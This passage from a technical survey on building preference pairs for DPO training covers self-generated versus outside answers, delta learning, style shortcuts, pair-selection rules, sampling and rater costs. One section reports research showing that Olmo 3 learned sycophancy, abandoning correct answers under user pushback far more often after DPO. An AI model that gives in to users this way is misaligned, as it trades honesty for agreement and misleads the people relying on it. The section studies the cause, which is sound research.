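A more serious failure came when Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with SLiC-HF, a version of the SLiC loss. After training on outside answers, Llama-3 won 66% of its comparisons, but a round of training on its own answers then cut its AlpacaEval score from 28.9% to 12.7%. With DPO, the same sequence had produced a gain of almost 13 points. The researchers suspect the loss function caused the drop, which the test did not predict.

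The test also can't show whether a policy can learn from answers much better than its own. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the finished online policy's answers would presumably have won most such comparisons, yet training the SFT model on them barely helped. The test's result therefore applies only to the outside dataset and labeller used, and it is most useful when the policy could plausibly write answers like the outside ones.

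### How good the chosen answer has to be

Pan and colleagues' formula for the DPO optimum helps explain what a policy learns from pairs sampled from other models. The formula reweights the reference model's probability of each answer by (π_w / π_l)^(1/β), where π_w and π_l are the distributions of chosen and rejected answers. With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10, so an answer 1.2 times as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones becomes about 6 times as likely, relative to an answer equally common in both. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum but moves in the same direction, so features that are more common in the chosen answers tend to become more common in the policy's answers, whether or not they make an answer better.

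The ratio of π_w to π_l reflects only the labeller's choices when both answers come from one policy, but it also reflects every difference between the models when the answers come from two.

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the quality of the chosen answer mattered more than that of the rejected one. They used a reward model to rank five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model from which Ai2 made Tülu 3, on different pairs of those answers. When the rejected answer was always the worst, choosing the best answer instead of the second worst raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen answer was always the best, rejecting the worst answer instead of the second best raised the score only from 33.6% to 36.5%.

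Improving the chosen answers also widens the gap between the two answers in each pair, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Raising the quality of the chosen answers while keeping the gap about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen answers added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that a model can improve by learning from the difference between two answers, even if both are worse than what it already writes. The simplest demonstration used bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was ranked above one with two raised it to 81, and the model made almost every word a heading. Reversing the labels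 lowered the average to 1.1. The pairs consistently ranked more headings above fewer, and DPO extended that pattern far beyond the three headings in the data.

They then tried the idea on a full preference-training stage. For Tülu 3, Ai2 had used answers from much larger models and paid roughly $10,000 for GPT-4o to judge them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, but took every chosen answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected answer from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with no judge. Training on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data. Qwen 2.5 3B itself scored 57.5, about the same as the starting model. When GPT-4o later judged the pairs, its labels matched the size-based ones 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels gave a score of 62.9.

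To explain how two weak teachers can improve a stronger student, Geng and colleagues analysed a simple linear classifier. They measured each model by α, the cosine of the angle between its weights and the correct weights, so that a perfect model has an α of 1. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves its weights along the difference between the two teachers. The useful part of that movement is proportional to

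(α_chosen − α_rejected) × (1 − α_student²)

A student with an α of 0.8 classifies about 80% of cases correctly, and teachers with 0.5 and 0.3 classify about 67% and 60% correctly. The useful part is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, which is positive even though both teachers are worse than the student. For a student with an α of 0.95, it falls to about 0.02. The teachers' own mistakes add noise, but in a model with many dimensions they rarely align with the student's mistakes, so the student can improve before the noise outweighs the useful part. Training for too long would teach the student the teachers' mistakes as well.

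The effect has limits in real models. Geng and colleagues trained on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers also helped only until they were about as good as the student's own. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the student worse, perhaps because training lowered the probability of both answers, which were better than it could write.

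These results conflict less with those of Pan and colleagues than they seem to. Both groups trained the same model, but Pan and colleagues saw their largest effects on AlpacaEval, while Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, reasoning or code. Some of Pan and colleagues' lower-ranked chosen answers may also have been well below the policy's level, and Geng and colleagues agree that quality matters in that range. Together, the results suggest that chosen answers should be at least about as good as the policy's own, and that even better ones mainly improve the style and helpfulness of chat answers.

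Later tests gave mixed results. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) extends the hypothesis to mathematical reasoning. SFT on a weak 7-billion-parameter model's answers made the student worse and SFT on DeepSeek-R1's made it better, but DPO on pairs from either source improved it by similar amounts. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), training on pairs from two search models, with 7 and 3 billion parameters, lowered an 8-billion-parameter student's score on a question-answering benchmark by 1.3 points. Model size was also an unreliable way to label the better answer to reasoning problems. When only one answer in a pair was correct, the larger model had written it about two thirds of the time.

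### The two kinds of pairs in Olmo 3

Ai2 adopted delta learning for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further SFT on Qwen3 32B's reasoning made Ai2's reasoning model worse. Ai2 kept Qwen3 32B's answers as the chosen ones but paired each with a rejected answer from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size. DPO on these pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 57.6% to 62.7%, and its score on a coding benchmark from 67.8% to 75.1%. The model's scores fell by two points on each of two other tests, one of easier mathematics and one of instruction following.

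The developers used only size-based pairs for the reasoning model because too few open models showed their reasoning to give a judge a large enough pool to choose from. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers directly, they combined size-based pairs with judged pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists 125,000 size-based pairs, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 judged from a pool of 23 open models, and 10,000 pairs of longer conversations. Ai2 reports that the size-based and judged pairs brought complementary gains.

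### Style marks that predict the label

If the same model always writes the chosen answer, the policy can learn to recognise that model instead of learning what makes its answers better. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how much a single mark of style, such as a bullet point, gives away. If the two models use the mark in shares p_c and p_r of their answers, then someone who saw only the mark could pick the chosen answer with accuracy

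1/2 + 1/2 × |p_c − p_r|

Suppose the model that writes the chosen answers uses bullet points in 80% of them, and the model that writes the rejected answers uses them in 30%. Only the chosen answer has bullet points in 56% of pairs (0.8 × 0.7), and only the rejected one does in 6% (0.2 × 0.3). In the other 38%, both answers have them or neither does, so a guess is right half the time. A policy could therefore get 56 + 19 = 75% of the labels right from bullet points alone, without learning anything about quality.

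Collecting more pairs doesn't reduce this bias, because the new pairs have it too. Averaging across subjects can also hide it. If one model uses a mark more often in mathematics and the other uses it more often in code, the overall difference may be zero, but a policy can still exploit the mark within each subject. By contrast, two answers sampled from one policy have the same chance of containing any given mark, so sampling alone doesn't make the mark predictive of the label. A labeller who prefers bullet points can still reintroduce the bias.

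Curci and colleagues tested fixed pairs, in which Qwen3-4B's answer was always chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's always rejected, on prompts from an earlier Ai2 preference dataset. They trained six small models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. All six improved on average with the dataset's original answers, which came from many models and were labeled by a judge. With fixed pairs, half of the models got worse, and the others stayed about the same or gained much less. Olmo 2 1B, the model for which Ai2 had built the dataset, gained 4.8 points with the original pairs and lost 0.1 on average with fixed pairs. Yet models trained on fixed pairs were about 27% more accurate at telling the chosen answers from the rejected ones, which is consistent with their having learned a shortcut.

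Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, while in the judged dataset the chosen answer was longer in 55% of pairs. Two of the Olmo 2 pairings had almost no difference in length, but formatting still separated the models. On grade-school mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only formatting ranked a chosen answer above a rejected one 83% of the time for one pairing and every time for another.

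This is good evidence that shortcuts were available, but it doesn't prove that they caused the poor results, because Curci and colleagues never removed the style marks and retrained. The fixed pairs also lacked both the judge and the variety of models in the original dataset. To test variety alone, they sampled answers from nine models, sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark score, and always chose the answer from the higher tier. Three of four students did better than with fixed pairs (Gemma 2 2B's gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points), but all four did much worse than with the judged dataset. It is also unclear why Geng and colleagues could match judged data with fixed pairs. Geng and colleagues used different generators, from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, but their students, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were about the same size as the three largest of Curci and colleagues'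 six.

### How Olmo 3 learned to give in to users

Blank and colleagues found a more worrying side effect in Olmo 3 7B. They asked the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then objected to each answer, for example by telling it that an expert disagreed or that it was wrong and should admit the mistake. They used 11 objections of varying force and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. The rate rose from 12% in the SFT model to 32% after DPO, and stayed about the same after the reinforcement learning that followed.

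No example in the preference data showed this behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs had more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in only 11 pairs, usually by pointing out something the model had missed. A judge found that 5.9% of the chosen answers agreed with the user, compared with 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one of the two answers endorsed a user's false assumption, it was the rejected answer almost 90% of the time.

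The problem came from the difference between the two generators. In the same test, Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When Blank and colleagues trained the SFT model on the size-based pairs alone, it gave in 35% of the time. When they reversed the labels, so that the small model's answers were always chosen, the rate fell to 0.6%. Both runs used the same prompts and answers, so reversing the labels must have caused the drop.

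They then trained 15 students on pairs from nine models in three families. The log of the ratio between the two generators' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation among the students. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' formula, in which the ratio of chosen to rejected distributions determines what the policy learns. Six other preference losses produced at least as much of the behaviour as DPO, while SFT on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of the increase.

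Training on the judged pairs alone caused less than half the increase that the full dataset did, probably because the chosen answers came from many models, some of which gave in less than Qwen3-32B. The original Tülu 3 pairs, which also had a judge's labels, slightly reduced the rate in Tülu 3 8B. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate more than doubled.

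Filtering the data didn't solve the problem. Blank and colleagues compared each pair's effect on the model's internal activations with the change DPO had caused. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 most suspicious pairs this way had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. Here, removing 60,000 pairs had little effect. Another method, which looks for pairs that push a model towards a described behaviour, did no better. Filtering probably failed because almost every pair carries a little of the signal. About 75,000 randomly selected pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could throw out most of the dataset and still have the problem.

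Neither Curci and colleagues nor Blank and colleagues trained a student on pairs of its own answers, so the case for such pairs here is mathematical. The mathematics gives strong reason to expect that a student trained on them won't inherit a difference between two generators, but such pairs don't protect against a labeller who prefers answers that give in.

### Choosing a source and mixing sources

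A developer who has a labeller and a stored dataset can begin with Sun and colleagues' test. The cut-offs below are rough, because they rest on five small models:

1. If the policy's own answers win more than about 60% of comparisons, train on them from the start.
2. If they win 40% or less, begin with a round of outside pairs from many models, with labels from a judge or human raters. Then repeat the test. Zephyr's share rose from 40% to 66% after one such round.
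3. If the share falls between these values, do a short training run with each source and compare the results, preferably with a different judge from the one that labelled the pairs.
4. If neither a judge nor a varied pool of models is available, pair a model about as good as the policy with a clearly weaker one. Before training, check whether length or formatting alone predicts the label, and test both generators for unwanted behaviour. Reading or filtering the pairs can't replace this check.

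Mixing sources within a round can also work. When Pan and colleagues added the policy's own answers as rejected ones, up to a tenth of the data, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. Increasing the share to a fifth did no better. When the chosen answers were poor, the same addition raised the score by only about 2 points, and even when they were good, the score on a test of truthfulness fell by 2. Pan and colleagues advise against much larger shares because other researchers have found them unstable, though in Sun and colleagues' experiment Llama-3 did best with only its own answers.

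Taking every chosen answer from another model and every rejected answer from the policy is usually a mistake. Pan and colleagues proved that DPO on such pairs nearly reduces to SFT on the chosen answers when the rejected answers are freshly sampled and β is small. The policy samples each answer in proportion to its current probability, so the pushes away from the sampled answers cancel out on average. In their experiment, this kind of DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval and plain SFT scored 35.8%. Such pairs would probably have helped little with a model like Olmo 3, which had stopped benefiting from imitation.

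If the policy's own answers are always the chosen ones or always the rejected ones, it can get every label right just by recognising its own writing. Liquid AI's method for LFM2 avoids this by putting sampled and stored answers into one pool, where either can be chosen or rejected. A developer can check any mixture by taking the pairs with one answer from each source and counting how often the policy's answer is chosen. The closer that share is to half, the less the source alone predicts the label.

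## Sampling answers and choosing which two to compare

A developer who trains a model on its own answers has to choose the prompts, how many answers to sample for each, and which two to pair. The choice of pair can matter a great deal. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), Xiao, Ye and colleagues found that changing only the rejected answer raised one model's AlpacaEval score from 26% to 48%.

### Prompts and the number of samples

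Developers usually take prompts from datasets they already have, but a prompt yields a useful pair only if the policy answers it sometimes well and sometimes badly. Suppose every answer is simply right or wrong, and the policy is right with probability p. Then n samples include at least one of each kind with probability

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

If the policy succeeds 10% of the time, two samples give one success and one failure 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Eight samples include at least one of each 57% of the time. If the policy always succeeds or always fails, no number of samples produces such a pair.

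| Success rate on the prompt | 2 samples | 4 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% or 90% | 18% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1% or 99% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 47% |

Drawing more answers per prompt can increase the number of answers needed for each pair. At a 10% success rate, drawing two answers per prompt yields one pair for every 11 answers, while drawing eight yields one for every 14, because some of the eight are drawn after the prompt already has both a successful and a failed answer. A developer with plenty of prompts can therefore draw few answers for each.

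Drawing more answers per prompt helps when prompts are scarce or when the hard ones matter most. Suppose the model has a 50% success rate on half of 1,000 prompts and 10% on the other half, and each prompt with both a correct and an incorrect answer gives one pair. Drawing two answers per prompt gives about 340 pairs, 26% of them from the harder half, while drawing eight gives about 780, with 36% from the harder half.

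A developer can also stop sampling a prompt as soon as it has produced both a correct and an incorrect answer, which takes about 10 answers on average at a 10% success rate. *BEACON* (2025) applies a similar idea to scored answers. It draws three answers per prompt, then uses a statistical rule to decide whether more are worth drawing, up to a total of 16.

### Temperature, duplicates and broken answers

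A higher temperature makes the samples more varied. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If the toy policy's three answers were single tokens, a temperature of 1.3 would raise C's probability from 1% to 2.4%, and a temperature of 0.7 would lower it to 0.2%. At least one of two samples would then be C about 5% of the time at 1.3, 2% at 1.0 and 0.4% at 0.7.

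Sampling at a high temperature produces rare good answers more often, but it also produces rare bad tokens more often, and one of those can spoil the rest of a long answer. The samples also become less typical of what the policy writes at the temperature used for its users. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, sampled at 1.0, and Xiao and colleagues at 0.8. Neither group reports a comparison with other temperatures, so these settings reflect convention more than evidence.

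At low temperatures, many samples are nearly the same. If the two answers in a pair are identical, the DPO loss stays at 0.693 whatever the policy does, so the pair wastes computing time. Near-duplicates are little better. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that, for a simplified policy, the DPO update follows the difference between the two answers' features, so a tiny difference gives a tiny update. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) adds that if all the answers to a prompt are near-duplicates, some aspects of the preferences can't be learned from them, however many comparisons a labeller makes.

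Answers that stop halfway or ignore the required format tend to get the lowest scores, so a rule that rejects the worst answer will keep choosing them, and the policy learns about formatting instead of content. *Q-Reflector* (2026) describes a typical way to filter out such answers, used for a model that checks actions in a graphical interface from screenshots taken before and after each action. Its developers sampled five answers per input, removed duplicates and answers that were cut off or badly formatted, and sorted the rest by whether the final verdict was correct. They kept at most two wrong answers per input and paired each with a correct one. This produced 559 pairs from 880 inputs, so at least 321 inputs gave none.

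They also note that this procedure would mark an answer with a correct verdict as chosen even if its explanation is wrong. A developer whose model often fails to finish its answers may want to keep some unfinished ones as rejected answers, to train the model out of this fault.

### Three rules for eight answers

When a reward model or judge has scored every answer, the developer needs a rule for picking two. Suppose eight answers to one prompt score 9, 8, 7, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 1, and the answer that scored 1 is in the wrong language.

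- Best against worst pairs the 9 with the 1. The gap is 8 points, and the label is almost certainly right, but the policy mainly learns to answer in the right language, which it already did seven times out of eight.
- Best against random pairs the 9 with any of the other seven. The average gap is 3.6 points, but one time in seven the rejected answer is the 8, and a small scoring error could reverse the label.
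- Best against moderately poor pairs the 9 with an answer about one standard deviation below the mean. The mean is 5.9 and the standard deviation 2.4, so the target is 3.5 and the nearest answer is the 4. The gap is 5 points, large enough to trust, and the rejected answer has the sort of fault that the policy often produces.

The usual rule is to pair the best answer with the worst, which works well with few samples. To test the rule with more samples, Xiao and colleagues generated answers to UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with the reward model ArmoRM, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on the best and worst answer to each prompt. The model's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 45.2% with five samples per prompt and 46.9% with 20, but it fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Three other models also did not improve steadily as the number of samples grew.

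To find out which pairs work best, they drew 200 answers per prompt and picked seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. These seven make 21 possible pairs. For each of the 21, they built a dataset and trained all four models on it. The table gives the results for the pairs where the best answer is the chosen one.

| Rejected answer | Llama-3-8B after SFT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B after SFT | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
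|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 200 | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| One below | 18.6% | 47.8% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| At the mean | 17.8% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| One above | 17.6% | 38.1% | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Two above | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the rejected answer should be two standard deviations below the mean. That position was best for all four models, but for Llama-3-8B-Instruct anything from there up to the mean did almost equally well. The results are stronger evidence against the two extremes than for any particular point in between. The position of the chosen answer needs less care. With the rejected answer held at two standard deviations below the mean, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 38.8% when the chosen answer was at the mean, 44.9% when it was one standard deviation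 above, and 48% when it was two above or the best of all.

Only about one answer in 44 falls more than two standard deviations below the mean of a normal distribution, so a developer with a handful of samples can't find one reliably. For that case Xiao and colleagues propose a simpler rule:

1. Sample n answers and score them all.
2. Pick five at random and reject the worst of the five.
3. Choose the best of all n.

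With this rule, scores rose as n grew from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. The worst of five answers is described as a stand-in for the answer two standard deviations below the mean, but on average it is only about 1.2 standard deviations below. The rule probably works because answers from a wide range of scores can fill this role well.

The improvement also requires a lot of sampling. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 49.1% with 400 samples per prompt and a rejected answer two standard deviations below the mean. An earlier team had reported 48.2% for the same model using DPO on the best and worst of five samples. The best answer improves slowly as samples are added. For normally distributed scores, it is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean with five samples, 1.9 with 20 and 2.7 with 200.

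### Why the worst of many teaches little

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the best and worst of many answers are statistical outliers, with scores so far apart that the logistic function in the loss levels off and the policy stops learning from the pair. Their own figures don't fit this explanation. ArmoRM's scores for one prompt had a standard deviation of 0.004, so even a gap of six standard deviations is only about 0.025, and σ(0.025) is 0.506, where the function is far from level.

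The DPO loss uses the policy's own margin, not the reward model's scores. That margin is zero for every pair at the start of training, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* explains, so a pair with a large score gap begins with the same weight as any other. Training loss fell lowest on the best-against-worst pairs, which suggests that the policy quickly separated them by some obvious difference and then had little left to learn from them.

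How often the policy writes the rejected answer may matter too. The policy writes an answer as bad as the worst of 400 only about once in 400 attempts, so making such answers rarer hardly changes what users see. The worst of five is a much more common kind of failure. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits Tajwar and colleagues' finding that a policy's own frequent mistakes make useful rejected answers.

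### Score gaps, length and one full recipe

Pairs with a small score gap did worst in these experiments. When the best answer was paired with an answer two standard deviations above the mean, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained only about 2 points over its starting score of 23.8%. Many developers therefore set a minimum gap, and Liu and colleagues combined one with other limits in their October 2026 recipe for LLM-jp-4. For each of their two models, they sampled answers with top-p at 0.95, which restricts each token to the most likely options that together make up 95% of the probability. They paired the best of four answers with the worst and dropped pairs whose answers differed in length by a factor of more than 1.5. The best answer had to score above 6 on the judge's 10-point scale and at least 2 points higher than the worst. They broke ties for the highest score at random, and if several answers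 tied for lowest, they kept up to two, each in its own pair.

Scores of 9, 7, 7 and 5 give one pair, the 9 against the 5. Scores of 9, 9, 6 and 6 give two pairs, with the same 9 against each 6. Scores of 8, 8, 8 and 7 give none because the gap is too small. Scores of 6, 5, 3 and 2 also give none, because the best answer isn't good enough to imitate. For safety prompts, the judge scored answers from 1 to 5, the best answer had to score above 3, and a gap of 1 was enough.

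This left 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,131 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Liu and colleagues trained on them for two passes with β at 0.5. Some prompts dropped out. For example, one set of mathematics problems gave the smaller model 5,000 pairs when it reasoned briefly and only 874 when it reasoned at length. With longer reasoning, the four answers to a problem were probably more often all correct, though the length limits may also have removed some pairs.

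With four samples, pairing the best answer with the worst is a safe rule, because the worst is on average only one standard deviation below the mean, well inside the range that worked for Xiao and colleagues. The other thresholds are harder to judge, because the published evaluation covers the finished models and doesn't compare different settings.

The length rule removes pairs with very unequal lengths, but it can still leave a bias toward longer answers. If the chosen answer were 20% longer in every pair, all the pairs would pass, and the policy would learn to write longer answers. If the chosen answer is longer in far more than half of the pairs, dropping some of those pairs will restore the balance.

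### Choosing what to label on a budget

All of these rules need a score for every answer. A reward model can provide those scores cheaply, but paying people to do it is expensive, so developers who use human raters have to choose the pairs before anyone has judged the answers.

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, choose pairs unlike those already labelled. For each candidate pair they compute a gradient, φ, which describes how a change in each of the model's weights would change the gap between the two answers' implied rewards. They add up φφᵀ over the labelled pairs to get a matrix V, then pick the candidate with the largest value of

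√(φᵀ V⁻¹ φ)

Suppose gradients could point in only two directions, and that nine labelled pairs have gradients in the first direction and one has a gradient in the second. A new pair in the first direction scores √(1/9), or 0.33, and a new pair in the second scores 1, so the second pair goes to the raters. Real gradients have as many dimensions as the model has weights, so Lin and colleagues compress each one to 8,192 numbers. They also scale all gradients to the same magnitude, which would otherwise depend partly on the length of the answers.

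In each round, Lin and colleagues sampled three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which makes 3,000 possible pairs, and labelled 50 of those pairs. Their way of choosing these pairs gave higher average rewards than random selection or two earlier methods, in tests of three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on summaries and long answers to questions. A reward model replaced the human raters and also graded the results, so the experiment doesn't show that people would notice the difference. For the biggest model, the advantage had largely disappeared by the last round, and Lin and colleagues expect selection methods to perform more alike as models grow.

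Han and colleagues choose all the pairs at once, before the first label, which suits developers who send work to raters in batches. They proved that the trained policy's expected shortfall from the best possible policy is governed by

(1/n) × tr(I Σ⁻¹)

where n is the number of labels, I measures how strongly each direction in the model's weights affects what the policy writes, and Σ measures how much the selected pairs reveal about each direction. With two directions, one four times as important as the other, and a share w of the labels spent on the important one, the trace is 4/w + 1/(1 − w). An equal split gives 10, and so does spending 80% on the important direction. The minimum is 9, at two thirds. The method therefore favours what matters most but keeps some labels for the rest.

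In an artificial problem with 16 answers per prompt, this design left a shortfall 58 to 61% smaller than that of a version of ActiveDPO that had to choose all its pairs in one batch and so could not learn between rounds. Drawing pairs in proportion to the policy's own probabilities did badly, because the policy concentrated on a few answers and raters would have compared those repeatedly. That result depends on the rewards being unrelated to the policy's probabilities, whereas after SFT a model's probabilities usually reflect answer quality to some extent. On real text, Han and colleagues selected half of an existing set of 160,800 pairs for a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and their selection beat an arbitrary half, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

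DOTA saves computing time instead of labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026), designed it to choose prompts before the policy answers them. They group similar prompts into clusters, sample pairs from a few prompts in each, and return most often to the clusters where the policy gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. The score for a pair is

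log π(rejected) − log π(chosen)

In the toy policy, a pair scores log(0.60/0.39), or 0.43, if B beats A, and log(0.60/0.01), or 4.1, if C beats A. The method also adds a bonus for clusters with few samples so that it doesn't use the same clusters every time.

With Llama-3-8B, DOTA used 30% of the prompts in each of three rounds and needed 5.97 × 10^18 arithmetic operations, against 19.80 × 10^18 for training on all of them. It averaged 42.8 on nine benchmarks, compared with 42.4 for the full data. Its developers report this threefold saving in computation, but nearly all of it comes from using fewer prompts. Training on a random 30% took slightly less computation than DOTA and scored 39.3, so DOTA's selection of prompts added about 3.5 points.

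The theory behind DOTA is weaker than its results. Zhang and colleagues argue that a high score means a large gradient, but they reset the reference model at each round, so every pair starts that round with the same weight. Unlikely answers do tend to produce larger gradients, which may be why the method works anyway. The score also adds up log-probabilities over whole answers. Longer answers nearly always have lower totals, so the method may favour pairs whose chosen answer is the longer one.

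However, in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent advantage over random pairs for a method that took about 20 times as long per cycle. They tested a version of a method that ActiveDPO had beaten and that had done worse than random selection on Llama-2 in Lin and colleagues' experiments, so the two sets of results agree more than they appear to. A developer with a cheap automatic labeller has little reason to start with anything but random prompts. If labels are expensive, Han and colleagues' method is worth testing against a random batch of the same size.

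### Pairs for long agent tasks

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by searching the web and reading pages before it answers. Each sample from an agent is a trajectory, the full record of its reasoning, actions and results. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sampled several trajectories for each research task from its SFT model, based on Qwen3-8B, and used a stronger model to score each one for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. It paired each of the two best trajectories with each of the two worst and dropped any pair with equal scores. Scores of 8, 6, 6 and 3 would give three pairs, because the pair of 6s would be dropped.

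DPO on about 21,000 such pairs raised the model's scores on all six benchmarks by 1.0 to 3.9 points. Its score on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, rose from 47.6% to 51.5%. Reusing each trajectory in two pairs gets more training out of samples that take a lot of resources to produce, but the four pairs from one task contain less information than four pairs from different tasks.

A label on a whole trajectory also doesn't show which step went wrong. Zhou and colleagues' tasks took 11 tool calls on average. If each call goes wrong 10% of the time, 69% of trajectories contain a mistake, but those average only 1.6 mistakes each. DPO would lower the probability of the nine or so good steps in a rejected trajectory along with the bad ones, except where the chosen trajectory contains similar steps that cancel the effect.

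*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends pairing single steps instead. Its method finds two attempts that reached the same web page with the same goal but then took different actions, one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. The pair might compare setting a ticket's priority to "High" with setting it to "Low" after identical earlier steps. This works for forms and other fixed interfaces, where attempts often pass through the same page. In open-ended research, two attempts may diverge at the first search and never reach the same state again, so comparing whole trajectories is more practical.

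## Labelling pairs with human raters

After a developer pairs the policy's answers, a person or a model has to mark the better one in each pair. Human raters did this first, and developers still check automatic labellers against them. Human labels cost much more than automatic ones, and raters find it especially hard to choose between two answers sampled from the same policy.

### The rater's task

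In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) describes the work of contractors on an OpenAI project. They read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of ChatGPT's answers.

In the simplest task, the rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks one. The software should put the answers in random order, so that a habit of picking the first one adds noise without favouring either source. Many developers also ask how strong the preference is. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) could call either answer much better or slightly better, or call the two about the same. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work with no midpoint, which ruled out ties. Anthropic still reduced the ratings to a plain choice between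 the two answers before training its reward model.

DPO needs a chosen and a rejected answer, so developers who let raters mark ties usually drop the tied pairs. Forcing raters to choose keeps these pairs, but the label on a true tie is random, and training on it moves the policy towards one of two equally good answers for no reason. Dropping ties does little harm when the policy can generate more answers.

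Ouyang and colleagues had their raters rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Four answers make six pairs and nine make 36, so a rater produces many labels from one reading of the prompt. However, the labels aren't independent. A rater who mistakenly ranks the worst of nine answers first gets eight pairs wrong. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, so they kept the comparisons from each prompt in one training batch.

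Written instructions define "better", and the definition can change within a project. The InstructGPT raters put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Developers also test raters before hiring them. Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants for their ability to spot harmful answers and sensitivity to the preferences of different groups, then trained the raters and answered their questions in a shared chat room. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) used a 15-minute qualification task with eight pairs of programs.

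During labelling, developers mix in pairs with known answers to catch raters who aren't reading. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour.

### What a label costs

The price of a comparison depends mostly on how long it takes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a difficult question. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports a rate of $18 an hour for raters who compared answers. At that rate, each 419-second comparison would cost about $2.10. In *Subjective Code Preferences*, raters compared about 90 pairs of programs an hour for €14, or €0.16 a pair. When they also had to write down their reasons, they compared six pairs an hour for about €15, or €2.50 a pair.

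Expert raters cost far more. *JudgmentBench* (2026) values its partner firms' time at $1,000 an hour and other annotators' time at $125. Its 3,069 judgments, about half of them comparisons and the rest scores against a rubric, were worth an estimated $48,500 in total, or about $16 each.

*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that a model judge costs at most $0.0025 per example if self-hosted and about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model. The estimate assumes about 10,000 tokens per example, which is enough for most comparisons.

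| Labeller | One label | 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted judge | $0.0025 | $250 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro as judge | $0.36 | $36,000 |
| Rater, quick comparison of programs | €0.16 | €16,000 |
| Rater, comparison of long answers | $2.10 | $210,000 |
| Rater, programs with written reasons | €2.50 | €250,000 |
| Expert-heavy panel | $16 | $1.6 million |

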